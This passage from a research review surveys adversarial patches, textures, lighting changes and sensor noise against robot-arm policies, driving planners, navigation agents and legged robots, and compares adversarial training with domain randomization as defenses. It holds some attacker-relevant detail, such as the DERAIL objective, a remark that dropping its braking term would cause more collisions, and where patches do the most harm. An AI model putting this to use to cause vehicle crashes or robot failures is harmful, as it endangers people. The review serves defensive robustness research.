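On the four policies not used in the search, the TAPDreamer patch raised failures by only two to four points more than noise did. The new patch raised them by another 35 to 52 points, so a tester who tried only the TAPDreamer patch might have badly underestimated how much optimization matters for these policies. π0 even failed more often than FastWAM, the policy for which Liu and colleagues had made the new patch. Keeping a policy's parameters secret may therefore give little protection, and a patch made for π0 itself could do even more harm.

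The patch's position mattered about as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the patch to fixed places on the table, away from the object, π0's failure rate fell from 74.0% to between 17.5% and 49.5%. The optimized patch in the lower left of the table did about as much harm as random noise under the object. Data augmentation that pastes random patches in random places would seldom put one in the most harmful position. A designer who trains with random patches should therefore put many of them under and around the objects the robot handles.

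An attacker can also choose what goes wrong by where they place the patch. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object. The five policies completed 7 of 300 attempts. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly.

### Trials on real arms

Chen and colleagues 3D-printed their textured objects and tested them in 100 trials per task with a Franka Panda arm and a single camera. The policy failed in about 67% of trials, even when the object's position shifted. With flat patches, it failed in 41% to 51% of trials, or 50% to 57% if the search had used EOT. The texture was the stronger attack, as in the study by Lee and colleagues. But the main text gives no failure rate for the same robot with ordinary objects, so we can't tell how many of the failures the texture caused.

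Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured performance both with and without an attack. They ran π0 on a PiPER tabletop arm with two cameras and used printed EDPA patches as the attack. Each task and condition had 100 trials, and object positions, camera viewpoints and sensing conditions varied randomly between trials. The table gives success rates. "Transferred defense" means that the policy's protection came from training on two other tasks.

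| Task | No patch, original | Patch, original | Patch, trained for this task | Patch, transferred defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82% | 29% | 59% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 70% | 22% | 50% | 47% |
| Stack cube | 64% | 18% | 43% | 41% |
| Long task | 56% | 12% | 42% | 40% |
| Average | 68.0% | 20.3% | 48.5% | 45.8% |

The patches cut average success by 48 points, despite random variation between trials. Adversarial training for the specific task recovered 28 of those. This is the best evidence so far that this training helps a real arm against printed patches, because the effect is large, it appears in all four tasks and each average is based on 400 trials.

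It also has important limits. Zhang, Yang and colleagues didn't test a random patch for comparison, so some of the 48 points may come from having something strange or obstructive in view. By default, they made their patches for the original policies, and in their simulations, new patches made for the defended policies removed much of the protection on the Long suite. The 48.5% on the real arm is therefore probably too optimistic if the attacker has a copy of the defended policy. Like Xu and colleagues, they didn't test any policy trained with random patches or domain randomization.

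For each of two tasks, Zhang, Yang and colleagues subtracted the original visual encoder's parameters from those of an encoder trained against adversarial patches on that task. To transfer the defense to a third task, they averaged the two differences, or "defense updates", and added the result to the encoder of a policy that had never trained on adversarial patches.

A plain average of the updates gave weaker protection, because updates from different tasks point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel. In simulation, the average of two updates had a length of 7.8, while the updates had an average length of 10.6. Scaling the average back up to 10.6 raised OpenVLA-OFT's success under reused patches from 76.6% to 95.4% on Goal and from 62.0% to 79.4% on Long. With fresh patches, the scaled version succeeded 81.2% of the time on Goal and 46.6% on Long.

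On the real arm, the transferred defense came within three points of one trained for the specific task, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from how the encoder processes images in general rather than from the details of each task. Reusing the defense also saves training for someone with many tasks, who can train against patches on only a few of them. The defense transfers only between policies with the same encoder architecture and starting parameters, and it protects only against the kinds of attack used in the original training.

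The same study shows that a second camera helps mainly when the attacker can't also put a patch in its view. With no defense, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 88.8% of attempts on Goal when the patch was in the main camera's view, 61.4% when it was in the wrist camera's view, and 22.2% when there were patches in both.

### Arm policies trained with domain randomization

No one appears to have published a test of a patch or texture optimized against an arm policy explicitly trained with domain randomization. Three studies described earlier come close, but Lee and colleagues report no randomization in training their policy, the spotlight attacker of Watanabe and colleagues had only six settings, and nobody optimized the simulated sensor attacks against the model.

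Researchers began training grasp planners on randomized synthetic data early on. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) extended the randomization to object shapes. Its network, trained on unrealistic, computer-generated objects, achieved an 80% success rate on real ones. Many grasp planners use a related kind of network, which scores possible grasps by their expected quality.

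Alharthi and Brandão attacked grasp quality networks in 2024. According to *AdvGrasp* (2025), their adversarial images lowered the predicted quality of grasps, but the attacks didn't address the physical grasp. A lower score doesn't necessarily make a robot drop anything; if the scores of all possible grasps fall together, for example, the robot may still choose the same one. An attack on such a network would be evidence about a randomized policy only if the network had trained on randomized data and the test counted failed grasps.

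Patches that change these scores can also be used to make a normal planner safer. *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes patches optimized to keep a robot from treating a person's hand, or objects next to it, as something to grasp. The work confirms that a patch can influence where a robot reaches.

Other attacks change the object's shape. *Adversarial Grasp Objects* describes ways to alter an object so that it looks much the same but scores lower on a standard measure of grasp reliability. *AdvGrasp* alters shapes to make objects harder for a gripper to lift and hold steady. Randomizing textures and lights can't help much against these attacks, because the robot may see the object accurately and still be unable to hold it. Training on many random shapes might teach the robot to find better grasps, but that is a different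 kind of protection from learning to ignore a misleading pattern.

For VLAs, the parts of the missing experiment already exist on closely related benchmarks. Kim and colleagues trained one policy on recorded images alone and another on a mixture of recorded and randomly redrawn images. The mixture raised overall success on LIBERO-Plus from 82.3% to 85.5%. Xu and colleagues have published code for making adversarial patches on LIBERO. Optimizing a new patch against each of the two policies, with a random patch as a control, would show directly whether this kind of randomization helps against an attacker. This may not take much computation, since Lee and colleagues optimized a complete object texture in about five hours on one consumer graphics card.

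## Results in driving

The published attacks on robot arms have not targeted policies trained with domain randomization. In driving, *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) optimized patches against four planners, one of which had been trained with data augmentation. The paper suggests that augmentation gave partial protection, but its larger test suggests the opposite. The planners differ in too many respects for either result to isolate the effect of augmentation.

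### Four planners and their score

All four planners join the images from a left, a front and a right camera into a panorama and convert it into a map of features seen from above. Each planner has a fixed list of candidate paths for the car. A learned "scoring head" uses the map to rate each path, and the planner returns the highest-rated one without a separate check that it is safe.

| Planner | Candidate paths | What the scoring uses |
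|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20, refined in two steps | One head that rates the refined paths |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | One head trained to imitate recorded driving |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | Imitation, plus predicted collisions, road departures and progress |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | The same kinds of head as GTRS-Aug |

The test bed was NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives in the United States and Singapore. A simulator drives the car along the chosen path and computes:

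score = N × D × (weighted sum of progress, time to collision, comfort and driving direction)

N is 0 if the car causes a collision and 1 otherwise, and D is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. A single collision therefore reduces the score for a scene to zero.

The planner chooses its path from recorded images, so its steering doesn't affect the images that follow, although Bouzidi and colleagues call this a closed-loop evaluation. Errors can't accumulate from image to image as they did for OpenVLA on LIBERO, so the test may understate the harm.

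### An attack on the choice of path

The attack, DERAIL, maximizes a weighted sum of three terms:

forward = average of xₜ − γ Σ|yₜ|

sideways = average of |yₜ| + μ max|yₜ|

braking = −(average of sₜ) + λ Σ(sₜ − sₜ₋₁)²

Here xₜ and yₜ are the forward and sideways positions of point t on the path, sₜ is the distance from that point to the next, and γ, μ and λ are constants. The first term favors driving fast and straight regardless of what is ahead, the second favors leaving the lane, and the third favors slow, jerky movement.

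Choosing the highest-rated path has no useful gradient, so the search instead uses an average of all candidate paths, weighted by their ratings. The final test uses the planner's real choice.

The braking term partly counteracts the forward term. In a smaller test with digital noise, removing the braking term raised the collision rate for three of the four planners, with GTRS-Dense rising from 48.7% to 57.0%. An attacker who only wants collisions could therefore cause more of them by omitting this term from the attack.

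For the patch tests, Bouzidi and colleagues digitally pasted a patch onto the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 meters ahead, rather than printing one. The patch was half as wide and half as tall as the vehicle's outline in the image, so it covered about a quarter of the outline's area. They optimized one patch for each driving log (a continuous recording), using EOT with random changes in position, size and angle, and tested it on the same scenes. The control was a patch with a random texture.

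### Does augmentation help against the patch?

The table shows what share of its score each planner lost to the optimized patch, first on one log and then across all tested logs. The collision rates are for all tested logs.

| Planner | Score lost, one log | Score lost, all logs | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 18.5% | 13.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
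| GTRS-DP | 15.2% | 2.9% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 10.2% | 7.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 26.2% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

On the single log, GTRS-Aug's score fell the least. Bouzidi and colleagues say this suggests that "augmentation-hardened encoders partially mitigate" the effect of patches. But every collision rate on that log is a multiple of one-twelfth, so it probably contained only about twelve usable scenes. If so, the optimized patch caused one additional collision for GTRS-Aug, two each for DiffusionDrive and GTRS-DP, and three for GTRS-Dense. Even the random patch lowered DiffusionDrive's score on this log by 9.5%, nearly as much as the optimized patch lowered GTRS-Aug's. A ranking based on so few scenes could easily be due to chance.

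In the larger test, which covered about half of the benchmark's 136 logs, GTRS-Aug lost more than twice as much of its score as either of the other GTRS planners. Its collision rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for GTRS-DP and 2.2 for GTRS-Dense. GTRS-Aug still collided slightly less often under attack than GTRS-DP did without a patch, so it is the better planner of the two even though it is less resistant to patches.

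Over all logs, random patches lowered no planner's score by more than 0.5%, so nearly all of the harm from optimized patches comes from the optimization. In the arm tests, however, noise patches often did substantial damage. The difference may be because a patch on the back of a car leaves the car's outline visible, while a patch on a table can cover something the robot needs to see.

The study's "attack success rate" counts any drop in score as a success, so it does not distinguish small drops from large ones. For GTRS-Aug, the optimized patch succeeded 50.8% of the time and the random patch 47.8%, even though only the optimized patch more than tripled the collision rate.

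### What "Aug" changes

In *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) built GTRS-Aug by changing an existing planner's training in two ways. They rotated the camera view horizontally and adjusted the correct answers to match. They also added a training stage in which an extra network component learns to distinguish between the most promising paths, guided by a slowly updated copy of the model.

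Together, the two changes raised the planner's score from 40.6 to 43.4 on a hard version of NAVSIM that includes synthetic scenes. Li and colleagues don't report a result for the rotations alone, and they didn't test any attack. The rotations prepare the planner for seeing the road from a different angle but don't vary the surface patterns of other cars, which the patch changes. There was therefore little reason to expect the rotations to help much against the patch.

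GTRS-Dense is the closest available comparison to GTRS-Aug, because it has the same kinds of scoring head and Li and colleagues describe no image rotations for it. It lost less performance than GTRS-Aug both to patches over all logs and to digital noise. Rotations may not explain the difference, because GTRS-Dense also trained on twice as many candidate paths, with half of them randomly left out of each batch, and without the extra training stage. Isolating the effect of augmentation would require comparing the original planner trained with and without rotations.

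### A short patch search

A longer search might also have produced much more harmful patches. By default, the search updated a patch once per pass through the log and made 10 to 20 passes, while the EDPA search for robot arms took 50,000 steps. The step size ranged from 0.01 to 0.1, depending on the planner, with color values between 0 and 1. At the smallest step size, 20 updates can change a color value by only about 0.2, so the patch would still resemble the random pattern it started from. The different step sizes could also explain some of the differences between planners.

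The planners were much more vulnerable to digital noise. Bouzidi and colleagues changed each color value in the front camera's image by at most 8 levels out of 255 and ran a new 20-step search for every scene. They compared DERAIL with an attack that only disturbs the image features and with DP-Attacker, which Chen, Xue and Chen designed for robot policies.

| Planner | Score lost, feature attack | Score lost, DP-Attacker | Score lost, DERAIL | Collisions, DERAIL |
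|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | −0.1% | 34.2% | 60.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 20.4% | 24.3% | 80.1% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 23.1% | 44.7% | 72.9% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 19.1% | 16.4% | 39.8% | 25.8% |

The feature attack did not harm DiffusionDrive, but an attack aimed at causing dangerous driving, with the same noise limit, cut its score by more than half.

GTRS-DP's score fell the least under patches over all logs but the most under noise. In a smaller test, adding a single noise pattern to every frame, instead of new noise for each scene, still lowered GTRS-DP's score by 75.6% and GTRS-Aug's by 50.8%. The small losses to patches are therefore weak evidence of robustness, although the noise results don't predict what a printed patch could achieve.

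Filtering the attacked images helped one planner and did little for the others. Blurring them reduced DiffusionDrive's loss from 57.8% to 33.0%. For GTRS-Aug, the best of three filters (color changes, blur and added noise) reduced the loss only from 65.1% to 60.3%, and added noise made GTRS-Dense slightly worse. As in the filter tests on robot arms, the planners weren't retrained, and Bouzidi and colleagues don't describe optimizing the attack to get past the filters.

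### From a wrong prediction to a crash

A wrong prediction is dangerous only if the car acts on it for long enough. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Dirty Road Can Attack* using OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps a car centered in its lane. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering angle can change, so fooling it for one camera image moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph. A successful attack therefore has to keep working as the car drifts and the view changes.

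The patch looked like a dirty repair to the road surface. Its optimization used a model of the car's motion to calculate how each steering error would change the following images. In 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time. It pushed the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds or less on average, while an average driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

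Sato and colleagues left adversarial training for lane detection to future work. They also considered comparing the detected lanes with a stored high-definition map, which a road patch can't alter. But ordinary errors in the car's estimated position would also cause mismatches, and therefore false alarms.

Some driving systems already have a simpler check of this kind. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three agents from a public competition in the driving simulator CARLA. Each agent is a complete driving program, made up of a learned model and conventional code that turns the model's predictions into steering and braking. The attacker knew the model's parameters but not the conventional code.

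Patches on the road brought all three agents to a stop. Wong and colleagues also tried two other patches on the TCP agent, one of random noise and one optimized without allowing for changes in light and color. Neither stopped the car, while the full attack stopped it in all three runs.

Patches meant to steer the car off course failed against TCP and a second agent, NEAT, even though they changed the direction the models predicted. Both agents compare this direction with the next GPS point on the route and follow the GPS point if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched off this rule in TCP, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without the rule, probably because of the controller that converts its predicted path into steering commands. For TCP, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated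 town.

The rule works because a patch can't change the GPS signal, but it doesn't help a car that has been tricked into stopping. It may also be weaker than these tests suggest, because the attacker didn't optimize against it. A patch that kept each error just below the rule's threshold might still cause harm. The tests covered only two places in one town, and Wong and colleagues turned off realistic lighting on the patches because it washed out the patches' colors.

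If a GPS rule corrects the steering, an easily misled model and a robust one may drive equally well, which complicates any comparison of training methods. A tester should run both models with the same surrounding code, once with its safety rules on and once with them off.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two other CARLA agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed loop. It simulated electromagnetic interference, false objects added to the camera images, and blur caused by sound waves. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Blurring every frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74.2 to 1.5. When only every eleventh frame was blurred, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser 70.

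Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller drops in score to its safety controller, which limits the actions Interfuser can take. The controller also made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time even without an attack. These scores come from a single 1.1 km route, and some are erratic. Under the strongest interference, Transfuser scored 0.3 when every frame was affected, 100 when every fourth frame was, and 21.6 when every eleventh was.

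They responded with a detector for attacked images and did not retrain the agents. Training the agents on simulated blur and interference would be worth trying, since it worked well for OpenVLA-OFT in Lu and colleagues' tests.

### Adversarial training of driving planners

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, adversarially trained two planners, UniAD and VAD. UniAD consists of connected modules that track objects, map the road, predict movement, predict which space will be occupied, and plan a path. The training adds noise to the camera images and to the signals between modules:

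minimize over θ: E[ max Σ wⱼLⱼ(θ, δ₁, …, δ₅) ], with the maximum over all δ within set limits

Lⱼ is the loss of module j, wⱼ is its weight, and δ₁ to δ₅ are the noise added at five points. All the noise is chosen to raise the combined loss, because noise aimed at separate modules can conflict. The method adjusts the weights during training to keep the modules in balance. Zhang and colleagues trained UniAD for three passes through the data, each of which took a day.

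The first test used recorded images and measured planning error, the average distance in meters between the planned and recorded paths over the next three seconds. The strongest image attack tested was AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. Ordinary adversarial training adds noise only to the images.

| Training | UniAD, no attack | UniAD, AutoAttack | VAD, no attack | VAD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
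| Original | 1.08 | 2.55 | 0.73 | 1.35 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 1.46 | 2.31 | 1.26 | 1.42 |
| Module-wise adversarial | 1.28 | 1.78 | 1.08 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, module-wise training prevented about half of the additional error under attack but raised the error by 0.2 m when there was no attack. The tradeoff was much worse for VAD, whose error rose by 0.35 m in normal driving and fell by only 0.11 m under attack. Some of the VAD results are also hard to explain. Under a different gradient attack, the defended planner had an error of 0.89 m, lower than its 1.08 m with no attack, so either the attack or the measurement probably had a problem.

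Zhang and colleagues then ran both planners in closed loop in CARLA, adding one fixed noise pattern to all camera images rather than a patch.

| Measure | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, driving score | 39.4 | 37.9 | 38.9 |
| UniAD, emergency braking success | 14.5% | 7.3% | 27.4% |
| VAD, driving score | 37.7 | 25.6 | 35.4 |
| VAD, emergency braking success | 14.5% | 0.0% | 11.8% |

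VAD appears to recover most of what it lost, with a defended score of 35.4, but the text of the study gives that score as 26.9, which would be a gain of only about one point. UniAD's overall score had barely fallen, so it had little to recover. Zhang and colleagues don't mention making new noise for the defended planners, and they report no closed-loop results for random noise or for the defended planners without an attack.

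Adversarial training also made UniAD more robust to natural variation, as it had made image classifiers more robust to random noise. Under simulated snow, frost, sensor noise and similar changes, its planning error was 0.15 m lower on average. However, every alternative that Zhang and colleagues trained for comparison was another form of adversarial training. A planner trained on random snow, blur and noise might have improved as much with less computation.

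## Results in navigation and walking

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) trained one simulated agent on random noise and another on adversarial textures, then ran new attacks on both, a comparison that none of the driving studies made. The agents move through a house and answer questions about it, such as which room the chessboard is in. Training on noise gave little or no protection, while training on adversarial textures gave a moderate amount. Studies of walking robots found a similar difference with pushes and sensor errors instead of textures.

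### Noise and adversarial textures in a simulated house

The agent, called PACMAN, has one component that navigates and another that answers the question from recent camera views. The attack changes the textures of furniture and other objects in the house:

1. It estimates how much each recent view contributes to the correct answer and selects the three most important views.
2. It selects the objects visible in those views.
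3. It draws the objects with a differentiable renderer and adjusts their textures to make the correct answer less likely.
4. It repeats the adjustment up to 60 times, using EOT over five viewpoints one meter from each object.

No pixel in the rendered view may change by more than 32 levels out of 255, which is much stricter than the limit on a printed patch. In the navigation tests, the textures are instead designed to make the agent stop too early.

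On the full test set, the attack cut the untreated agent's accuracy from 50.2% to 6.2% when the agent started ten steps from its target, and from 39.9% to 3.4% when it started fifty steps away. Two earlier attacks, designed for static scenes, cut accuracy only to between 13% and 17%. An attacker in a real building can't choose the agent's question or route, so Liu and colleagues also tested the same textures with different questions about the same object and with different starting points, and accuracy was still only 7% to 10%.

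They then compared three versions of the agent on 110 questions in five houses: one with no special training, one trained with added Gaussian noise, and one trained with adversarial textures. They optimized new textures against each version, with full access to its parameters. The distances show how far the agent was from its target when it stopped.

| Training | Correct, Gaussian noise | Correct, texture attack | Distance, Gaussian noise | Distance, texture attack |
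|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 22.1% | 5.7% | 1.20 m | 1.39 m |
| Gaussian noise | 32.9% | 8.5% | 1.09 m | 1.32 m |
| Adversarial textures | 38.9% | 23.6% | 1.01 m | 1.17 m |

Noise training raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points under noise but by only 2.8 points under attack. With 110 questions, the standard error of the 2.8-point gain is about 3.5 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Under attack, the adversarially trained agent scored 15 points higher than the noise-trained one, a difference of about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The adversarially trained agent's six-point lead under Gaussian noise is less than one standard error.

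These standard errors are approximate. None of the percentages matches a whole number of questions out of 110, so each is probably an average over several runs or starting points. Extra runs make the averages more precise, but not as much as the same number of new questions in new houses would.

The three versions rank in the same order by navigation distance. Under attack, noise training brought the agent 0.07 m closer to its target, and adversarial training 0.22 m. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the distances varied between attempts, so it is hard to judge whether the smaller difference is real.

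This comparison meets most of the requirements for a fair test, but Gaussian noise is a narrow form of randomization. It doesn't change the material of a sofa, the position of a lamp or the angle of the camera. An agent trained with thousands of materials might do better than 8.5%, but no later navigation study appears to have tested this.

The adversarially trained agent still gave the wrong answer more than three-quarters of the time under attack. It faced the same kind of attack in training and testing, so an attack found by a different search might do more harm. The comparison doesn't include results without noise or attack, so it doesn't show whether either kind of training made the agent worse in normal scenes.

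The whole study took place in simulation. The textures were less effective in the dataset's original renderer than in the one used to optimize them. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to image compression and small differences between the renderers. Printed textures might similarly lose some of their effect.

### Patches on the object a robot is looking for

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) designed a partly transparent patch that an attacker could print and stick on one object, because replacing the surfaces of several pieces of furniture is difficult in a real room. The robot had to find an object of a given type in a simulated copy of a real building. The researchers optimized the patch's colors and transparency to hide the patched object from the robot's object detector, using viewpoints all around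 it.

The table shows the share of attempts in which the robot found its target. "Altered texture" is the researchers' version of the attack by Liu and colleagues.

| Target | No attack | Altered texture | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV monitor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Plant | 93.8% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Bed | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Chair | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Sofa | 100.0% | 100.0% | 78.6% |
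| Toilet | 81.3% | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Average | 94.9% | 84.4% | 72.5% |

The percentages are consistent with roughly 14 to 20 attempts per target, and each target appeared in only one scene, so the differences between targets may mean little. The average drop of 22 points is much larger than its standard error of about 5.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often the detector missed the TV monitor from about 120 viewpoints. The detector missed it in 19% of views with no patch, 30% with a random patch and 98% with the fully optimized patch, so most of the harm to detection came from optimization.

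The robot still found the monitor in 60% of attempts. One likely reason is that it keeps moving, so it sees the monitor from many views and may need to recognize it in only a few. Movement let small errors accumulate in robot arms, but here it may have given the robot more chances to recover. Another possible reason is that the researchers optimized the patch in one renderer and tested navigation in another that doesn't support transparent materials.

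The navigation test didn't compare the optimized patch with a random one, so it can't show how much of the 22-point drop came from optimization. Chen and colleagues also didn't test a physical robot or any defense.

### Changing the lights

Randomization should work better against an attacker who can only change the brightness of a room. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on two navigation policies, SPOC and FLaRe. Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained SPOC in simulation to imitate shortest paths, then ran it on a real robot without further training. FLaRe is a version of SPOC with additional reinforcement learning.

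In the static attack, the attacker searches for one harmful light brightness per navigation attempt. In the dynamic attack, the attacker also switches the light on or off whenever this would turn the robot further from its target. The table shows how many of the attempts that succeeded in normal light failed under attack.

| Policy and task | Random brightness | Searched brightness | Searched brightness with switching |
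|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23.2% | 60.4% | 96.2% |
| SPOC, fetch an object | 75.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SPOC, visit every room | 23.8% | 52.4% | 70.7% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12.2% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17.3% | 68.8% | 93.6% |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15.1% | 57.5% | 74.8% |

The search seems far more harmful than random brightness, but much of the difference may come from the search having more tries. The random control tries one brightness per attempt, while the search replays the same attempt at different brightness levels and stops at the first failure. If repeated random tries failed independently, about three to six of them would do as much harm as the search in every row except SPOC's fetching task, whose percentages fit only eight attempts.

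The harmful brightness levels also seem to differ from one attempt to the next. When Li and colleagues tested SPOC at fixed levels across the whole range, its average success in finding objects varied by only about ten points and showed no clear trend, but they still found a harmful level for most individual attempts. The harmful rotations may likewise differ from image to image in the tests by Engstrom and colleagues.

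Switching the light equally often but at random times did nearly as much harm as well-timed switching in most tests. When SPOC had to visit every room, 69.5% of attempts failed with random switching and 70.7% with timed switching. The gap was largest on FLaRe's fetching task, where 74.3% failed with random switching and 93.6% with timed switching. Randomly switching the lights during training would therefore be an obvious defense to try, but Li and colleagues left training against lighting attacks to future work.

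In *AdvNav*, Li and Jiang (2026) attacked the camera images of agents that follow written directions. They added smooth noise that resembles fog or dust on the lens, and refined the noise using only the agent's action probabilities and results. The attack succeeded 49.7% of the time against the HAMT agent, and 66.0% and 87.3% of the time against two versions of MapGPT, which uses a large language model to choose its route. The attacker needs access to the camera feed, so these rates don't predict the effect of a pattern placed in a room.

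Defenses for navigation have received much less attention. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) lists six representative defenses, and training with domain randomization is not among them. Two of the three physical defenses on the list were designed for image recognition in general. The third, Embodied Active Defense, lets the agent move and gather more views before it decides, which might help against a patch like the one on the TV monitor. Wang and colleagues also note that safety studies often use different datasets and rarely compare their methods directly.

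### A learned attacker for a four-legged robot

Research on walking robots has tested randomization against adaptive attacks more directly. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, the attacker is itself a policy that learns by reinforcement learning. It observes the robot and chooses a disturbance at each moment, and its training solves:

maximize over φ: E[ Σ γᵗ(−aₜ + rₜ) ] − λR(φ)

Here φ denotes the attacker's parameters, and aₜ is 1 until the robot fails and 0 afterwards. The attacker earns the extra reward rₜ for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its motors. R penalizes abrupt changes in the attack, λ sets the strength of that penalty, and γ discounts later rewards.

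When the researchers instead rewarded the attacker for lowering the robot's reward, the robot never fell. That reward depended heavily on details of walking, such as keeping to the right speed, so the attacker learned to make the robot walk badly.

The first test used a simple policy that walked across flat ground in simulation without seeing the terrain. Four kinds of random push, with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. By the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, this suggests a failure rate below about 0.3% under random pushes. The learned attacker, with the same force limit, made the robot fall every time.

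People weren't much better than random pushes at finding this weakness. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to push the same simulated robot with a joystick and interfere with its steering. Only three made it fall, and their attacks took an average of 4.0 to 11.5 seconds. An attacker trained for this comparison, limited to five changes per second and given no data on the robot's joints, took 1.4 seconds. A robot that withstands disturbances people think of, such as the glove and plush giraffe in OpenAI's tests, may still be easy to attack.

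To test the effect of randomization, the researchers trained one policy without random pushes and another with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times per second. They then trained a copy of the randomized policy further on learned attacks to produce a third policy. Finally, they trained a new attacker against each policy and lowered the attacker's force limit until the robot no longer fell.

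The randomized policy withstood more force than the plain one but could still be toppled by a force within the 100-newton limit. The version trained on attacks needed the most force to topple. This is good evidence that random pushes gave partial protection and that training on attacks added more. But no version had the same amount of extra training on random pushes, so some of the added protection could come from training for longer.

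### Retraining the attacker

The study also attacked a much stronger controller, which a winning team used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The attacker could change the robot's speed and turning commands, add errors of up to 3° to its estimated tilt, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to its feet. No single disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. Changing the commands and the tilt estimate also destabilized the physical robot, although the attack failed when the tilt errors were limited to 2°.

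The researchers then continued the controller's training, replacing the random disturbances with learned attacks 5% of the time. After this training, a new attacker trained against the controller couldn't make the robot fall, either in simulation or in physical tests, even with tilt errors of up to 5°. The added training had little effect on normal walking, as the average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 m/s on four kinds of terrain.

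One attacker's failure doesn't rule out other weaknesses, because each attacker's training run tends to settle on a single strategy. In the study, one policy's training included pushes only from roughly the front or back. The first attacker learned to push the robot over from one side. After the robot trained on that attack, a second attacker found that it was still vulnerable from the other side. The robot resisted pushes from both sides much better only after a second round of training. Adversarial training may therefore need several rounds, with a new attacker each time.

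### How closely pushes resemble patches

In both cases, training may include each part of the attack but not the harmful combination. An attacker who changes the push five times per second makes about seven pushes in 1.4 seconds. If each push can go in one of eight directions, there are about two million possible sequences, even before counting differences in force and steering. The most harmful sequence also depends on how the robot is moving, so random training is unlikely to include it often.

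The two attacks also differ in ways that make it risky to apply the walking results to patches. A patch can have thousands of independent color values, so optimization may add even more to its effect than to that of a push. But the pushing attacker can react to the robot's movements, while a printed patch stays the same. A strong enough push will topple any robot, whereas a policy could in principle ignore a patch that hides nothing important. The study didn't attack the robot's view of the terrain, so it gives no direct evidence about misleading images.

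The closest later study, *Keep on Going*, used the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Its attacker disturbed the robot's sensor readings and motor commands in simulation, and learned both when to intervene and what to change. The table shows how often the robot stayed upright while crossing difficult terrain or following a sequence of movements.

| Disturbance in the test | Trained without disturbances | Trained with randomization | Trained on learned attacks |
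|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned attacker | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

The randomized policy handled random disturbances well but failed every time against a learned attacker with the same limits. This is strong evidence of a weakness, regardless of which policy the attacker originally trained against.

The 95.7% figure is less certain because *Keep on Going* doesn't specify whether the researchers trained a new attacker against the finished policy. If they reused an attacker from the policy's training, the result may overstate the protection.

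The researchers also tested the physical robot on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, without an attacker. The policy trained on attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials, depending on the terrain, and they report a 40% improvement over the randomized policy. The policy trained on attacks also completed a two-minute dance routine, while the randomized policy lost its balance after 65 seconds.

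## Training against the attack, and where randomization still helps

In the simulated house and on walking robots, training on optimized attacks protected policies better than training on random ones. For a printed patch, this training alternates between making the patch more harmful and updating the policy to withstand it. It still uses domain randomization, because both the patch and the policy have to work in many scenes.

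### Adversarial training step by step

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained image classifiers this way. For a robot, with EOT added, the procedure is:

1. Draw a batch of scenes with the usual random lighting, camera positions and object positions.
2. Fill a patch with random noise and put it where it doesn't hide anything the robot needs to see.
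3. Keep the policy fixed and change the patch in small steps that raise the policy's average loss over several random views.
4. Keep the patch fixed and update the policy on scenes with the patch and an equal number without it.
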